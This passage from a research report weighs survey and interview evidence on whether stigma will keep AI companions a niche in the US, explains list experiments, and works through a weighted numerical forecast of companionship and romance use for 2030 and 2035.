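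A third participant told his friends that he did not use AI. Many of them were artists who strongly opposed the technology, so he might also have hidden using a chatbot to write emails. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mixture of stigma around chatbot relationships and stigma around using AI at all. It cites earlier research in which Replika users hesitated to disclose their relationships after bad reactions, while ChatGPT users at work or in education faced accusations of laziness and dishonesty. In the paper's own interviews with 30 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT, people struggled to reconcile their chatbot relationships with social norms.

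For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community devoted to romance with AI. They cite one count of more than 670,000 social media posts on the subject in China, with 70 million views, yet their interviewees still met stigma offline. Publicity, which Replika's co-founder Kuyda takes as a sign of fading shame, can evidently grow well ahead of acceptance.

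How easily users can hide a companion also depends on the product. A text conversation with a companion looks like any other, and one user in another study could tell relatives that the chatbot was for business. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 companion users to keep a photo diary for three weeks and imagine their companions appearing beside them through special glasses. The participants thought a companion with a visible body would expose a private relationship to other people's judgement. If companies move from text to robots or virtual bodies, users may feel more stigma even if public attitudes stay the same.

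All these samples are small and self-selected. The researchers recruited mainly through online communities for people with AI companions, and Chen and Hiniker also approached people who had already shared their experiences publicly. People with the most to hide are the least likely to respond. If half of all users keep their companion secret from everyone, and open users are ten times as likely to volunteer for an interview, secretive users will make up about 9% of the sample instead of 50%. Online communities can also bias a sample in the other direction, because members who share stories of ridicule may come to expect more of it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, list stigma among the risks that emerged from 18 interviews, but that doesn't show how many users experience it.

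A larger survey suggests that interviews do miss secretive users. In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 15% (roughly 365 people) regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Of these users, 30% said their human partner knew nothing about it, and 69% said it was somewhat or extremely important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use. By contrast, nearly all the users with human partners in the 13 interviews described earlier had told their partners.

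Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that the company Qualtrics ran its survey online and filled quotas for sex, region and race, so the sample was not random. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Besides the 30% whose partners knew nothing, 11% said their partner was somewhat aware and 14% mostly aware, which leaves up to 45% whose partners were fully aware. But among users whose partners knew something, only 28% said the partner knew about more than half of their use. The two institutes behind the report promote marriage and call AI romance "counterfeit", so they may have been inclined to stress the secrecy.

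Even an accurate figure for secrecy within couples would not measure stigma. People may hide an AI companion from a partner for the same reason they hide an affair: they fear a quarrel or a divorce, even if they don't expect anyone to find them pathetic. Asking single users whether their friends know about the companion would be a better test, because it removes jealousy as a motive.

### Estimating what people will not admit

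A list experiment can get honest answers from people who would lie to an interviewer. Researchers randomly divide a sample into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have broken a bone". The second sees the same four plus a sensitive one, "I have had a romantic relationship with an AI chatbot." Participants report how many statements are true of them, but not which ones.

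These invented results show how it works with 1,000 people in each group.

| Number of true statements | Group with four statements | Group with five statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | 320 | 299 |
| 2 | 400 | 394 |
| 3 | 190 | 207 |
| 4 | 30 | 43 |
| 5 | – | 2 |
| Average | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the average count of harmless statements should be about the same in both. The extra 0.08 in the second group's average must come from the sensitive statement, so about 8% of people have had a romance with a chatbot. If only 3% of a similar sample admit to one when asked directly, about five in eight of those who have had one are hiding it. That gap measures how much disapproval they expect.

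Keeping answers secret makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. The 95% confidence interval around the 8% runs from about zero to 16%. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give 3% with a margin of error of less than one point, but it would measure only what people admit. The researchers would need about 33,000 participants to reduce the list experiment's margin to two points.

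Careless answers also distort the result. People who click at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, and that difference of 0.5 counts as a 50% admission rate. If 5% of each group do this, an estimate that should be 8% comes out at about 10% (0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 50 = 10.1). The design also doesn't protect the two people who answered "five", because they have admitted to everything on the list. Researchers can reduce that risk by choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

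The method may work better for measuring contempt than romance. If the sensitive statement were "I think people with AI partners are pathetic", the true share who agree might be 40%, and a margin of eight points would matter less. If only 25% agreed when asked directly, researchers would have good evidence that some people were hiding their contempt out of politeness.

### The missing trend

To base a forecast on online dating, we need to know how fast the stigma is changing, which requires a survey that repeats a question in the same words. The nearest thing to a repeated question is one from YouGov about romance. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports that in spring 2026, 78% of Americans said they definitely could not have a romance with a chatbot, compared with 81% who ruled it out in October. The difference is close to what chance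 alone could produce, and the question is about people's own wishes rather than stigma.

The trend in stigma is therefore unmeasured. None of these surveys asked what people think of companion users in the same words at two dates. Kuyda's belief that the shame is fading and the opposite belief that it will last both rest on impressions. A suitable question would copy the form of the statement about online daters that Pew used from 2005 to 2015:

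> Do you agree or disagree with the following statement? "People who use AI chatbots for companionship are desperate."

A neutral question might measure the level of stigma more accurately, but keeping the old item's form allows a comparison. Pollsters should ask all adults the question every time and publish the results for users and non-users separately. A random half of the sample could hear "romance" instead of "companionship", which would show whether AI friends are gaining acceptance faster than AI lovers. A second statement, that such people are out of touch with reality, would measure how many respondents think users are deluded.

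Asking the original question about online daters in the same survey would also provide a benchmark. If agreement with both statements fell together, people might be growing more tolerant generally of how others find company.

A forecaster needs to track more than public contempt for AI companions. *Social Robots for Human Companionship*, a dissertation on companion robots, treats perceived stigma, anticipated stigma and self-stigma as successive steps in a person's decision whether to adopt one. A forecaster could measure anticipated stigma by asking survey respondents, "If you used an AI chatbot for companionship, how comfortable would you be if your friends found out?" People who have never used one can answer too, and their answers might show who is staying away out of embarrassment.

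The surveys would have to be large or far apart to detect a decline in stigma. Two surveys as large as Pew's February 2026 survey can reliably detect a change of about 2.3 percentage points. If the stigma of AI companions faded by one point a year, as it did for online dating, the two surveys would need to be more than two years apart. With samples of 1,000, they would need to be nearly five years apart.

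Replika turns ten in 2027. Online dating was about that old when Pew first asked about it, so a survey series on AI companions that began in 2027 would also miss the early years.

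## Testing the prediction that stigma will keep AI companions a niche

Nobody has recorded how the stigma around AI companions is changing, so forecasters can't extrapolate the trend. They can still use existing data to test the prediction that stigma will keep AI companions a niche. If shame is keeping people away, it should affect who uses AI companions, what reasons non-users give and how fast use grows.

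### Who expects a niche

Few people have publicly predicted under their own names that stigma will keep AI companions a niche, and the clearest statement of that prediction is anonymous. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) what share of American adults would use AI for companionship daily in 2027, 2030 and 2040. One person who gave a low forecast wrote that "social stigma will suppress widespread adoption in conservative or regulated contexts", and expected regulation and limits on the AI itself to reduce use too. Another thought most people would find AI companionship unfulfilling and might see relying on it "as a kind of failure".

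Most of the panel expected far wider adoption than the niche prediction. Three quarters of the experts gave a central forecast of 16% or more for daily use in 2040, and the share of people who have ever used a companion must be at least as high as the share who use one every day. Even a forecast of 5% daily use would be compatible with well over 10% of people having tried one.

Nelson, an expert quoted in Quartz, said that only a small section of the population, mostly men, has ever sought sexual and emotional connection through media such as sex texting and online forums. She expected the same of AI, but she attributed the small numbers to limited demand. She mentioned stigma only to explain why women are less likely to be public about dating a chatbot, so in her account it hides use and doesn't prevent it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, describes AI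 companionship as currently "still niche", but adds in the same sentence that experts think it could become common.

In its strongest form, the niche prediction says that many Americans would like an AI companion but will never try one, because they expect others to look down on them. Better and cheaper products wouldn't change this, and ever-use would stay below 10% of adults. If that is right, four things should follow:

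- Groups that disapprove more of AI companions should use them less.
- People who stay away should give embarrassment as a reason.
- People who expect to be judged should be less willing to use one.
- Use should stop growing while disapproval stays high.

### Age groups

The table below combines Pew Research Center's June 2026 figures on harm with its February figures on use. The last two columns divide use by the share of each age group that uses chatbots at all.

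| Age | Say chatbots hurt lonely people | Use chatbots for emotional support | Emotional support, among chatbot users | Companionship, among chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 20% | 30% | 11% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 13% | 21% | 10% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 2% | 9% | 4% |

Use is higher where disapproval is higher, the opposite of what the niche prediction implies. Much of the age gap in use exists because older people are less likely to use chatbots for anything. Adults under 30 are ten times as likely as those over 65 to use them for emotional support, but only about three times as likely among chatbot users. Habit seems to matter too. The Imagining the Digital Future Center counted 66% of daily AI users as companion users, compared with 49% of those who use AI a few times a week, though its definition of companion use is much broader and includes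 entertainment.

This is weak evidence against the prediction, because people can believe chatbots are harmful without looking down on those who use them. The comparison also doesn't show whether the people who disapprove of chatbots are the ones using them. Among adults under 30, 23% said chatbots help lonely people, and 20% used them for emotional support. If nearly all the users came from the group that said "help", few people who disapproved would be users, and the table would look the same. Pew asked the two questions in separate surveys, so its published results can't show how much the two groups overlap.

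### Twenty-one countries

Comparing countries gives the niche prediction more support. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025. It asked part of each national sample how excited they were about AI companions, and 52% across the 21 countries were at least somewhat excited. In the United States, only 25% were, and 36% were not excited at all, the highest share of any country surveyed.

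The same survey asked about use of AI in the past year for "companionship or support, including mental health support". The published tables don't say so, but this question must have gone only to people who had used AI. In the United States, 54% of adults said they had used AI in the past year, but 61% said they had used it to learn something new, so the two figures can't both cover all adults. The last column below is the share who used AI for companionship or support multiplied by the share of adults who had used AI.

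| Country | At least somewhat excited about AI companions | Used AI for companionship or support, among AI users | Rough share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| Canada | 33% | 20% | 12% |
| France | 38% | 22% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 40% | 27% | 17% |
| Japan | 42% | 30% | 14% |
| Brazil | 55% | 41% | 29% |
| South Korea | 67% | 40% | 29% |
| Nigeria | 82% | 55% | 48% |
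| India | 83% | 59% | 51% |

Across all 21 countries, the correlation between excitement and use among AI users is 0.96, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect straight line. Leaving out the United States barely changes it.

Most of the correlation between excitement about AI companions and using AI for companionship probably reflects how people in each country feel about AI in general. Excitement about companions also has a correlation of 0.90 with using AI to make images, video and audio, which has nothing to do with loneliness. If we control for media-making, the correlation between excitement and companionship use falls to about 0.8, which is still high, so attitudes to companions may matter in their own right.

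But being excited about AI companions is closer to wanting one than to approving of other people who have one, and people who already use them have a reason to be excited. People can also be unexcited about AI companions without stigmatizing them. In Brazil, 22% were not excited at all about AI companions, three times the share in South Korea, yet AI users in the two countries were about equally likely to have used AI for companionship or support.

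Ipsos's recruitment method may also exaggerate how unusual Americans are. Ipsos drew its American sample from a panel recruited at random but relied on volunteers elsewhere, and volunteer panels tend to inflate rare behaviour. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed people in seven Western countries (4,641 in total) and found that 31.5% of Americans had used AI for emotional support, compared with 24.6% of Germans and 20.2% of French people. This put Americans near the top, though the United Kingdom was highest at 59%. Ipsos had the United States well below all three countries. A forecaster who relied on only one of these surveys could conclude that Americans are unusually reluctant or unusually keen, depending on the survey.

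### Why people stay away

Asking people is the most direct way to find out whether embarrassment keeps them away. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the 51% of American adults who never use a chatbot about five possible reasons.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | 83% |
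| Worried about how companies will use their personal information | 54% | 24% | 79% |
| Doubt that the answers are accurate | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| Unsure how chatbots work | 29% | 26% | 55% |
| Fear of being judged | 3% | 11% | 14% |

Fear of judgement was by far the least common reason non-users gave for not using chatbots. About 7% of American adults (14% of non-users) mentioned it, and less than 2% (3% of non-users) called it a major reason. Two thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 5% said they were very or extremely likely to.

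These answers are evidence against the idea that shame keeps people away from chatbots in general, but few people are ashamed to ask a chatbot for a recipe. The prediction is about companionship, and most of the people whose answers could settle it were never asked. Between 35% and 39% of American adults use chatbots but not for emotional support or companionship. They already know how the products work and have accepted the risk to their privacy, so we would learn much more about stigma from their reasons for not confiding in one.

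People may also say they are "not interested" out of shame. A man who would feel pathetic talking to a chatbot about his divorce may say that it doesn't interest him, and he may believe it. Researchers could separate the two by asking half of a sample whether they would try an AI companion, and the other half whether they would try one if nobody could find out. If 12% said yes to the first question and 20% to the second, fear of other people's opinions would be holding back about eight adults in a hundred. The comparison would still miss people who would think less of themselves for using one even if nobody else knew.

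### People who expect to be judged

If anticipated stigma deters people, those who expect more of it should be less willing to use an AI companion. No published study seems to have estimated this relationship. The closest research is mostly interviews with people who already have an AI companion.

Shame and continued use appear together in those interviews. Manoli and colleagues found that shame was prominent among the ChatGPT and Replika users they interviewed. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), participants said telling people about an AI companion could have serious consequences. They became careful about whom they told, but those who saw harms in their own use didn't stop. Chen and Hiniker interviewed young adults, some of whom felt ashamed of their AI relationships, while others were planning a future with a companion. One woman told her companion that she was pregnant,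 and they role-played prenatal check-ups and shopping for baby clothes.

These studies show that stigma doesn't always drive users away once they are attached to an AI companion. They can't show how many people stigma kept from starting to use one, because the researchers interviewed only people who had started.

A survey could do better by measuring stigma and use in the same people. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) measures both in people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns. Its questionnaire covers how often they use chatbots for emotional support, whether they think less of themselves for it, and how much stigma they think the public attaches to it. Any correlation in its data would describe people in distress, who may put up with more disapproval than others because they need the help more.

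Amat-Lefort and colleagues published coefficients for the effects of demographic traits, but not stigma, on the intention to use AI for emotional support. Single people had a weaker intention than people with partners, with a coefficient of −0.26 after controlling for age, religion, social status and country. This is consistent with stigma deterring single people, since the stereotype of the desperate user applies mainly to them. But the effect is small compared with that of age (−0.65 for people over 65 relative to those aged 25 to 34), and there are other explanations, such as people with partners having relationship problems to discuss.

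The same survey suggests that fear of judgement can also increase use. Users rated expressing their feelings "without fear of judgment" at 4.09 out of 5 as a benefit, just behind low cost and constant availability. Someone who is ashamed of being depressed may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a friend. So even if stigma around AI companions keeps some people away, stigma around personal problems could lead others to use them.

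Even a strong correlation between anticipated stigma and low use wouldn't prove that one causes the other. Suppose 500 people like AI and 500 dislike it, and 30% of the first group and 70% of the second expect ridicule for having a companion. Suppose also that 20% of the first group and 4% of the second plan to try a companion, whether or not they expect ridicule. Stigma then has no effect on anyone's plans. Yet only 8.8% of the people who expect ridicule plan to try a companion, compared with 15.2% of everyone else, because the people who expect ridicule are more likely to dislike AI.

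Using an AI companion can also change how much stigma people expect. Someone who has told friends about one and been mocked will expect more stigma than someone who has never thought about it. In a survey, this could make users look more worried about stigma than non-users and hide a real deterrent effect.

An experiment would avoid both problems. If a good survey had found that few people look down on companion users, researchers could tell this to a random half of a group of non-users and then offer everyone in the group a free trial. If more of the informed half accepted, anticipated stigma must have been putting some non-users off.

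### Growth despite disapproval

Chatbots in general have spread quickly among people who are uneasy about them. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reports that the share of Americans using AI chatbots doubled from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. In the 2025 survey, 66% of Americans were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its possibilities.

Pew's figures show the same pattern. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, chatbot use rose from roughly a third of adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, when 40% thought AI would be bad for society. Pew worded its question more strictly in 2026, so the change in wording can't explain the rise.

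Worry about AI clearly hasn't stopped people from using it. It is unknown whether the same is true of using AI for companionship, because no survey has measured that use among American adults twice with the same wording. The three closest figures show that treating different surveys as a single trend would be misleading.

| Survey | Question | Who the percentage covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
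| AP-NORC, July 2025 | Ever used AI for companionship | All adults | 16% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for companionship | All adults | 4% |
| Ipsos and Epoch AI, June 2026 | Ever used an AI service for friendship or companionship | AI users | 10% |

If between half and two thirds of adults use AI, the newest figure for companionship, from a survey that Ipsos (2026) ran with the research group Epoch AI, is equivalent to 5% to 7% of all adults, which is close to Pew's result. Comparing the unadjusted figure with earlier ones doesn't justify claiming that companionship has more than doubled in the four months since Pew's survey, or that it has fallen by more than a third in the year since AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025).

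A repeated survey question would also need to allow for people who have a companion but don't think of it as one. In *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), 11.8% of the chatbot users studied chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. If users became more embarrassed about the label, a survey that asked only about "companionship" might show use stalling while it was growing.

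The only consistent data series measures time spent in companion apps, which rose by 22% among Americans between early 2025 and early 2026. This doesn't suggest a stall, but a few devoted users could account for the increase.

### The reply that few people want one

If AI companions remain rare, it may be because most people find them unappealing. In that case, a decline in stigma would bring in hardly any new users.

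Some evidence supports this view. In a Pew survey, far more non-users said they weren't interested in chatbots than said they feared being judged. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, found that people who tried a companion were also unenthusiastic. The researchers approached passers-by at places such as fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had them chat for 15 minutes with a Replika character called Jackie. Participants then rated Jackie's potential as a companion from 1 to 7. The average was 3.29 for whether the connection could be meaningful and 2.55 for whether they could feel in tune with Jackie, both below the midpoint of 4.

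However, demand could be substantial even if the average rating is low. Ratings varied widely, and if they roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of participants rated Jackie above the midpoint for meaning and about 15% for feeling in tune. The sample wasn't random, and liking a chatbot for 15 minutes is different from wanting to keep one. Still, if 15% of adults felt this in tune with a chatbot, there would be enough potential users to pass the 10% threshold.

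Participants may also have rated Jackie lower because of stigma. They were using a researcher's phone in a public place, and calling a chatbot a good companion could have felt embarrassing. Many people who have AI companions weren't looking for one, so stated interest may not predict what people will do after a year of using a chatbot for work. Low demand is at least as good an explanation as stigma for why most people don't have AI companions, but nobody has yet separated their effects.

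### How the prediction has done so far

The prediction that stigma will keep AI companions a niche has probably failed already if any emotional use of AI counts. The best estimate is that 10% to 20% of American adults have used AI this way at least once, and the share of people who have ever done something rarely falls. Stigma may still have kept the figure lower than it would otherwise have been.

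The prediction holds so far for romance, which about 2% to 6% of adults have ever had with an AI. That could mean that adoption has a low ceiling, or only that it is spreading slowly. The prediction would fail for romance too if a good random survey found that the share was above 10%.

The prediction can't yet be judged for companionship in the stricter sense, which counts only what users themselves describe as companionship. Estimates range from 4% to 10%, so only the highest reaches the threshold, and no survey shows how fast this use is growing.

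The evidence that stigma is what limits use is weaker than the evidence on how many people use AI companions.

| What should follow if stigma limits use | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Age groups that disapprove more use AI companions less | Contradicted: adults under 30 are the most critical and use them most | Weak, because Pew asked about harm and not contempt |
| Countries keener on AI companions use them more | Supported: correlation of 0.96 | Weak, because general enthusiasm for AI explains much of it |
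| Non-users give embarrassment as a reason | Mostly contradicted: 14% mention it, 3% as a major reason | Moderate for chatbots, weak for companions |
| People who expect to be judged are less willing to use one | Not yet known: interviewed users feel shame but carry on | Very weak, because the interviews leave out anyone who was deterred |
| Use stops growing while disapproval stays high | Contradicted for chatbots, not yet known for companions | Moderate for chatbots, very weak for companions |

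## Making a forecast with numbers

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast what percentage of American adults will report using AI for companionship daily. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in AI companies or on AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute gave the panelists a starting point of 6%, from AP-NORC's July 2025 poll.

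### What the panel expects

| End of year | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8–15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11–25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16–40% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers, but the public's median for 2040 was lower, at 20%. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, and one in ten expected daily use above 60% that year.

The Forecasting Research Institute also summarised the participants' written reasons. People with high forecasts expected stigma to decline as companionship became part of platforms people already use. They also pointed to loneliness, better products and children who grow up talking to machines. Several people with low forecasts expected "persistent social/cultural resistance", which they thought could lead to regulation. Others thought the novelty would wear off. Nobody has measured a trend in stigma, so neither side could cite one.

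None of the published reasons mentions online dating. One forecaster with a high estimate chose Facebook as a precedent because about half of American adults used it daily by 2021. Another, with a low estimate, suggested that the likely ceiling was the share of adults who use therapy, which that person put at about a quarter. These two precedents give a range of about 25% to 50% for the eventual level.

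The starting figure comes from an AP-NORC poll that asked only about companionship, but the Forecasting Research Institute will accept a poll on "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships" to settle the question. In Pew's February 2026 survey, two and a half times as many people used chatbots for emotional support as for companionship, so a poll with the wider wording could show a large rise even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* also mixes the two measures when it says that use under the wider wording will reach 15% in 2030, "up from 6% today".

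The 6% is uncertain. Cheddar's *40% of US adults have used AI for work tasks* reports that AP-NORC surveyed 1,437 adults, which gives a sampling error of just over one percentage point. The 6% is also hard to reconcile with Pew's 4%, and anyone who trusts Pew more should lower the whole series.

The panel has not published a revised companionship forecast with its latest waves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts raised their estimates of AI's overall impact slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and 68% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the summer wave, which covered health, growth and life satisfaction. The results of both waves are compatible with more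 AI companionship.

### Dates and bets from forecasting sites

In late November 2025, the Metaculus estimate on MaxR's page was that most Americans will know someone who has dated an AI by October 2032. This was the median of 92 forecasts.

That date implies a lot of secrecy. If each American has 100 acquaintances, as in the earlier example, half of Americans would know someone who had dated an AI once 0.7% of adults had done so openly (1 − 0.993^100 ≈ 0.5). About 4% of adults have probably had a romance with an AI already. If that point is still in the future, any given acquaintance must have less than about a one-in-six chance of learning of such a romance (0.7 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.17). The forecasters may also have been counting only close friends, or assuming that fewer people have dated an AI.

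Questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, set very different thresholds. One, from *Markets by Scott Alexander*, is whether at least 350,000 Americans will be talking weekly in 2028 to an AI they consider a romantic companion. Traders put the chance at 87%. If 5 to 16 million adults have ever had such a romance, it would be enough for 2% to 7% of them to be talking to one weekly in 2028. The traders' estimate looks low, perhaps because they doubt that anyone will produce a reliable count.

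Manifold's *Will there be an AI Companion app* asks whether a dedicated companion app will have 500 million monthly users before 2035. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* listed the chance as 68% in June 2026. Character.AI claimed about 20 million monthly users in 2025, so one app would need about 25 times as many. The question excludes general assistants, where most companionship seems to happen, so it could resolve "no" even if half of adults confided in ChatGPT.

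### Converting daily use into ever-use

The panel forecasts daily use, but the thresholds for niche and mass adoption concern ever-use. Converting one into the other requires knowing what share of the people who have ever used AI for companionship do so every day. In AP-NORC's poll, this share was 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%. Among American teenagers it was 18%, as *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) found that 72% had used an AI companion and 13% used one daily.

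A third survey falls in between. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of adults had used such an app and 8% called themselves frequent users, a ratio of 24%. "Frequent" may mean less than daily, so the ratio for daily users could be lower.

| Panel's median for daily use | Implied ever-use at 37.5% | At 24% | At 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (2027) | 27% | 42% | 56% |
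| 15% (2030) | 40% | 63% | 83% |
| 30% (2040) | 80% | impossible | impossible |

The panel's median for 2030 therefore implies mass adoption unless more than half of the people who have ever tried AI companionship are using it daily by then (15 ÷ 30 = 50%). The impossible entries show that the ratio of daily users to people who have ever tried it can't stay fixed. The ratio will fall as more people try AI companionship and quit, and rise if companionship becomes a routine part of assistants that people already open every day.

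### Starting values and four paths

The worked forecast below is this report's own illustration. It estimates what a good random survey would find at the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. Most of its inputs are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

The forecast starts by assuming that 7% of adults use AI for what they describe as companionship and 4% use it for romance. These are the midpoints of the ranges from current surveys, 4–10% and 2–6%.

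Other surveys would give very different starting points. The Institute for Family Studies' *Robots Aren't Just Coming for Your Jobs But for Your Relationships Too* found that 1% of American adults under 40 had an AI friend. Verasight's 35% would mean the country had already reached mass adoption, but many Verasight respondents probably counted ordinary assistants as companion apps, since only 49% of adults told Pew that they use chatbots at all and 3% had ever used Character.AI.

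Growth follows one of four paths, each based on an earlier technology:

- Online dating rose from 11% of adults in spring 2013 to 37% in January 2026, or two percentage points a year (26 ÷ 12.7). Changes of survey method probably exaggerate this a little.
- Vibrators reached about half of adults after roughly a century on sale, or half a point a year.
- Internet pornography spread faster, but no dated series shows how fast. The illustration assumes four points a year, slightly more than online dating managed in its quickest recorded period.
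- Sex dolls seem never to have caught on, so this path has no growth.

IVF is missing because most adults never need it.

The no-growth path gets a weight of 30%, close to the 2 in 7 chance from the earlier comparison that use of an intimate technology stays low. Online dating gets 40% because it has the best record of ever-use and is the closest match. The other two get 15% each. The weighted pace is 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.475 points a year.

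Romance with chatbots should grow more slowly. In YouGov's surveys, 39% of adults did not rule out a deep emotional bond with a chatbot, but only 19% did not rule out a romance. The illustration therefore halves every pace for romance (19 ÷ 39 ≈ 0.49).

### Adjusting for the differences

The differences between AI companions and online dating described earlier should change the pace. The illustration turns the main ones into percentages.

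| Difference | Companionship | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| General assistants reach people who weren't looking | +40% | +10% |
| Stigma probably lasts longer than it did for online dating | −10% | 0 |
| Companies and legislators may restrict the product | −10% | −10% |
| Total change in pace | +20% | 0 |

The forecast includes a smaller increase for romance with assistants because OpenAI has dropped its plan to allow mature content. It doesn't subtract anything for stigma there because the YouGov responses already reflect it. Some of the people who said they could never have a romance with a chatbot were presumably embarrassed by the idea.

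On the online dating path, companionship therefore grows by 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 points a year and reaches 7 + 4 × 2.4 = 16.6% in 2030. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Path | Weight | Companionship, 2030 | Companionship, 2035 | Romance, 2030 | Romance, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth (sex dolls) | 30% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Slow (vibrators) | 15% | 9.4% | 12.4% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
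| Online dating | 40% | 16.6% | 28.6% | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| Fast (pornography) | 15% | 26.2% | 50.2% | 12.0% | 22.0% |
| Weighted average | | 14.1% | 22.9% | 7.0% | 10.6% |

Straight lines are a simplification, since products usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The no-growth path is also a little too low, because young people who have tried a companion keep turning 18. New adults will replace about 15% of the adult population in nine years. If 7% of them use chatbots for companionship, like the under-30s in Pew's survey, and 1% of the people they replace did, like the over-65s, the total rises by about one percentage point (0.15 × 6). If we instead use Common Sense Media's figure and assume 72% of the new adults have tried a companion, the total rises by more than ten points. The true rise is probably nearer the low end, because many people who have "tried an AI companion"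 were just curious.

### Probabilities for each outcome

Even if one of these paths is exactly right, a survey could give a different figure because of its wording, its sample or an error in the starting value. The illustration assumes a two-in-three chance that the survey result falls within a factor of 1.5 of the path's figure. For today's 7%, this gives a 95% range of about 3% to 15%, which covers nearly all of the gap between Pew's 4% and AP-NORC's 16%.

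For a path with figure m, the chance that a survey finds less than a threshold T is Φ(ln(T ÷ m) ÷ ln 1.5), where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. On the online dating path, m for companionship in 2035 is 28.6%. For the mass adoption threshold of 30%, ln(30 ÷ 28.6) ÷ ln 1.5 = 0.12, and Φ(0.12) is about 0.55, so the chance of mass adoption on that path is about 45%.

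Doing this for every path and applying the weights gives the chances for companionship in 2035:

- Mass adoption: 0.30 × 0.000 + 0.15 × 0.015 + 0.40 × 0.453 + 0.15 × 0.898 = 0.32
- Niche adoption: 0.30 × 0.811 + 0.15 × 0.298 + 0.40 × 0.005 + 0.15 × 0.000 = 0.29

The remaining 39% is the chance of partial adoption. The table also includes any emotional use, which starts at 14% and follows the same paces as companionship. Emotional use is the closest of the three to the definition of an AI companion used for the thresholds.

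| Kind of use | Year | Niche (below 10%) | Partial (10% to 30%) | Mass (30% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 2030 | 37% | 54% | 8% |
| Companionship | 2035 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Romance | 2030 | 77% | 23% | under 1% |
| Romance | 2035 | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Any emotional use | 2030 | 8% | 70% | 22% |
| Any emotional use | 2035 | 7% | 49% | 44% |

The forecast depends most on how mass adoption is defined. By 2035, mass adoption is about as likely as not if any emotional use counts, and very unlikely if only romance does. Two people using different definitions could make opposite forecasts for the same country and both conclude that they were right.

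The panel forecasts much higher use than the illustration does. At AP-NORC's ratio of daily use to ever-use, the illustration's 14.1% ever-use in 2030 converts to about 5% daily use, a third of the panel's median. Much of the gap comes from the starting figures. The panel expects daily use to grow two and a half times between 2025 and 2030, and the same growth from the illustration's starting figure of 7% would give 17.5%, not far above its 14.1%.

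### What changes the answer

The next table shows how the forecast for companionship in 2035 changes with the starting value, then with the weight on online dating. When that weight changes, the other weights are scaled to keep the total the same.

| Assumption | Weighted average | Niche | Partial | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above (start 7%, online dating 40%) | 23% | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Start at 4% | 20% | 38% | 35% | 27% |
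| Start at 10% | 26% | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| No weight on online dating | 19% | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| 80% weight on online dating | 27% | 10% | 49% | 41% |
| All the weight on online dating | 29% | under 1% | 54% | 45% |

Even if Kuyda is completely right that AI companions will follow online dating, and we add an extra 20% for the advantages of general assistants, the chance of mass adoption by 2035 is slightly below one half, because online dating took a long time to reach 30%. The niche outcome, however, would be nearly ruled out. Someone who rejects the analogy altogether should still put the chance of mass adoption at about one in four, since other intimate technologies have also spread widely.

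### Mistakes to look for

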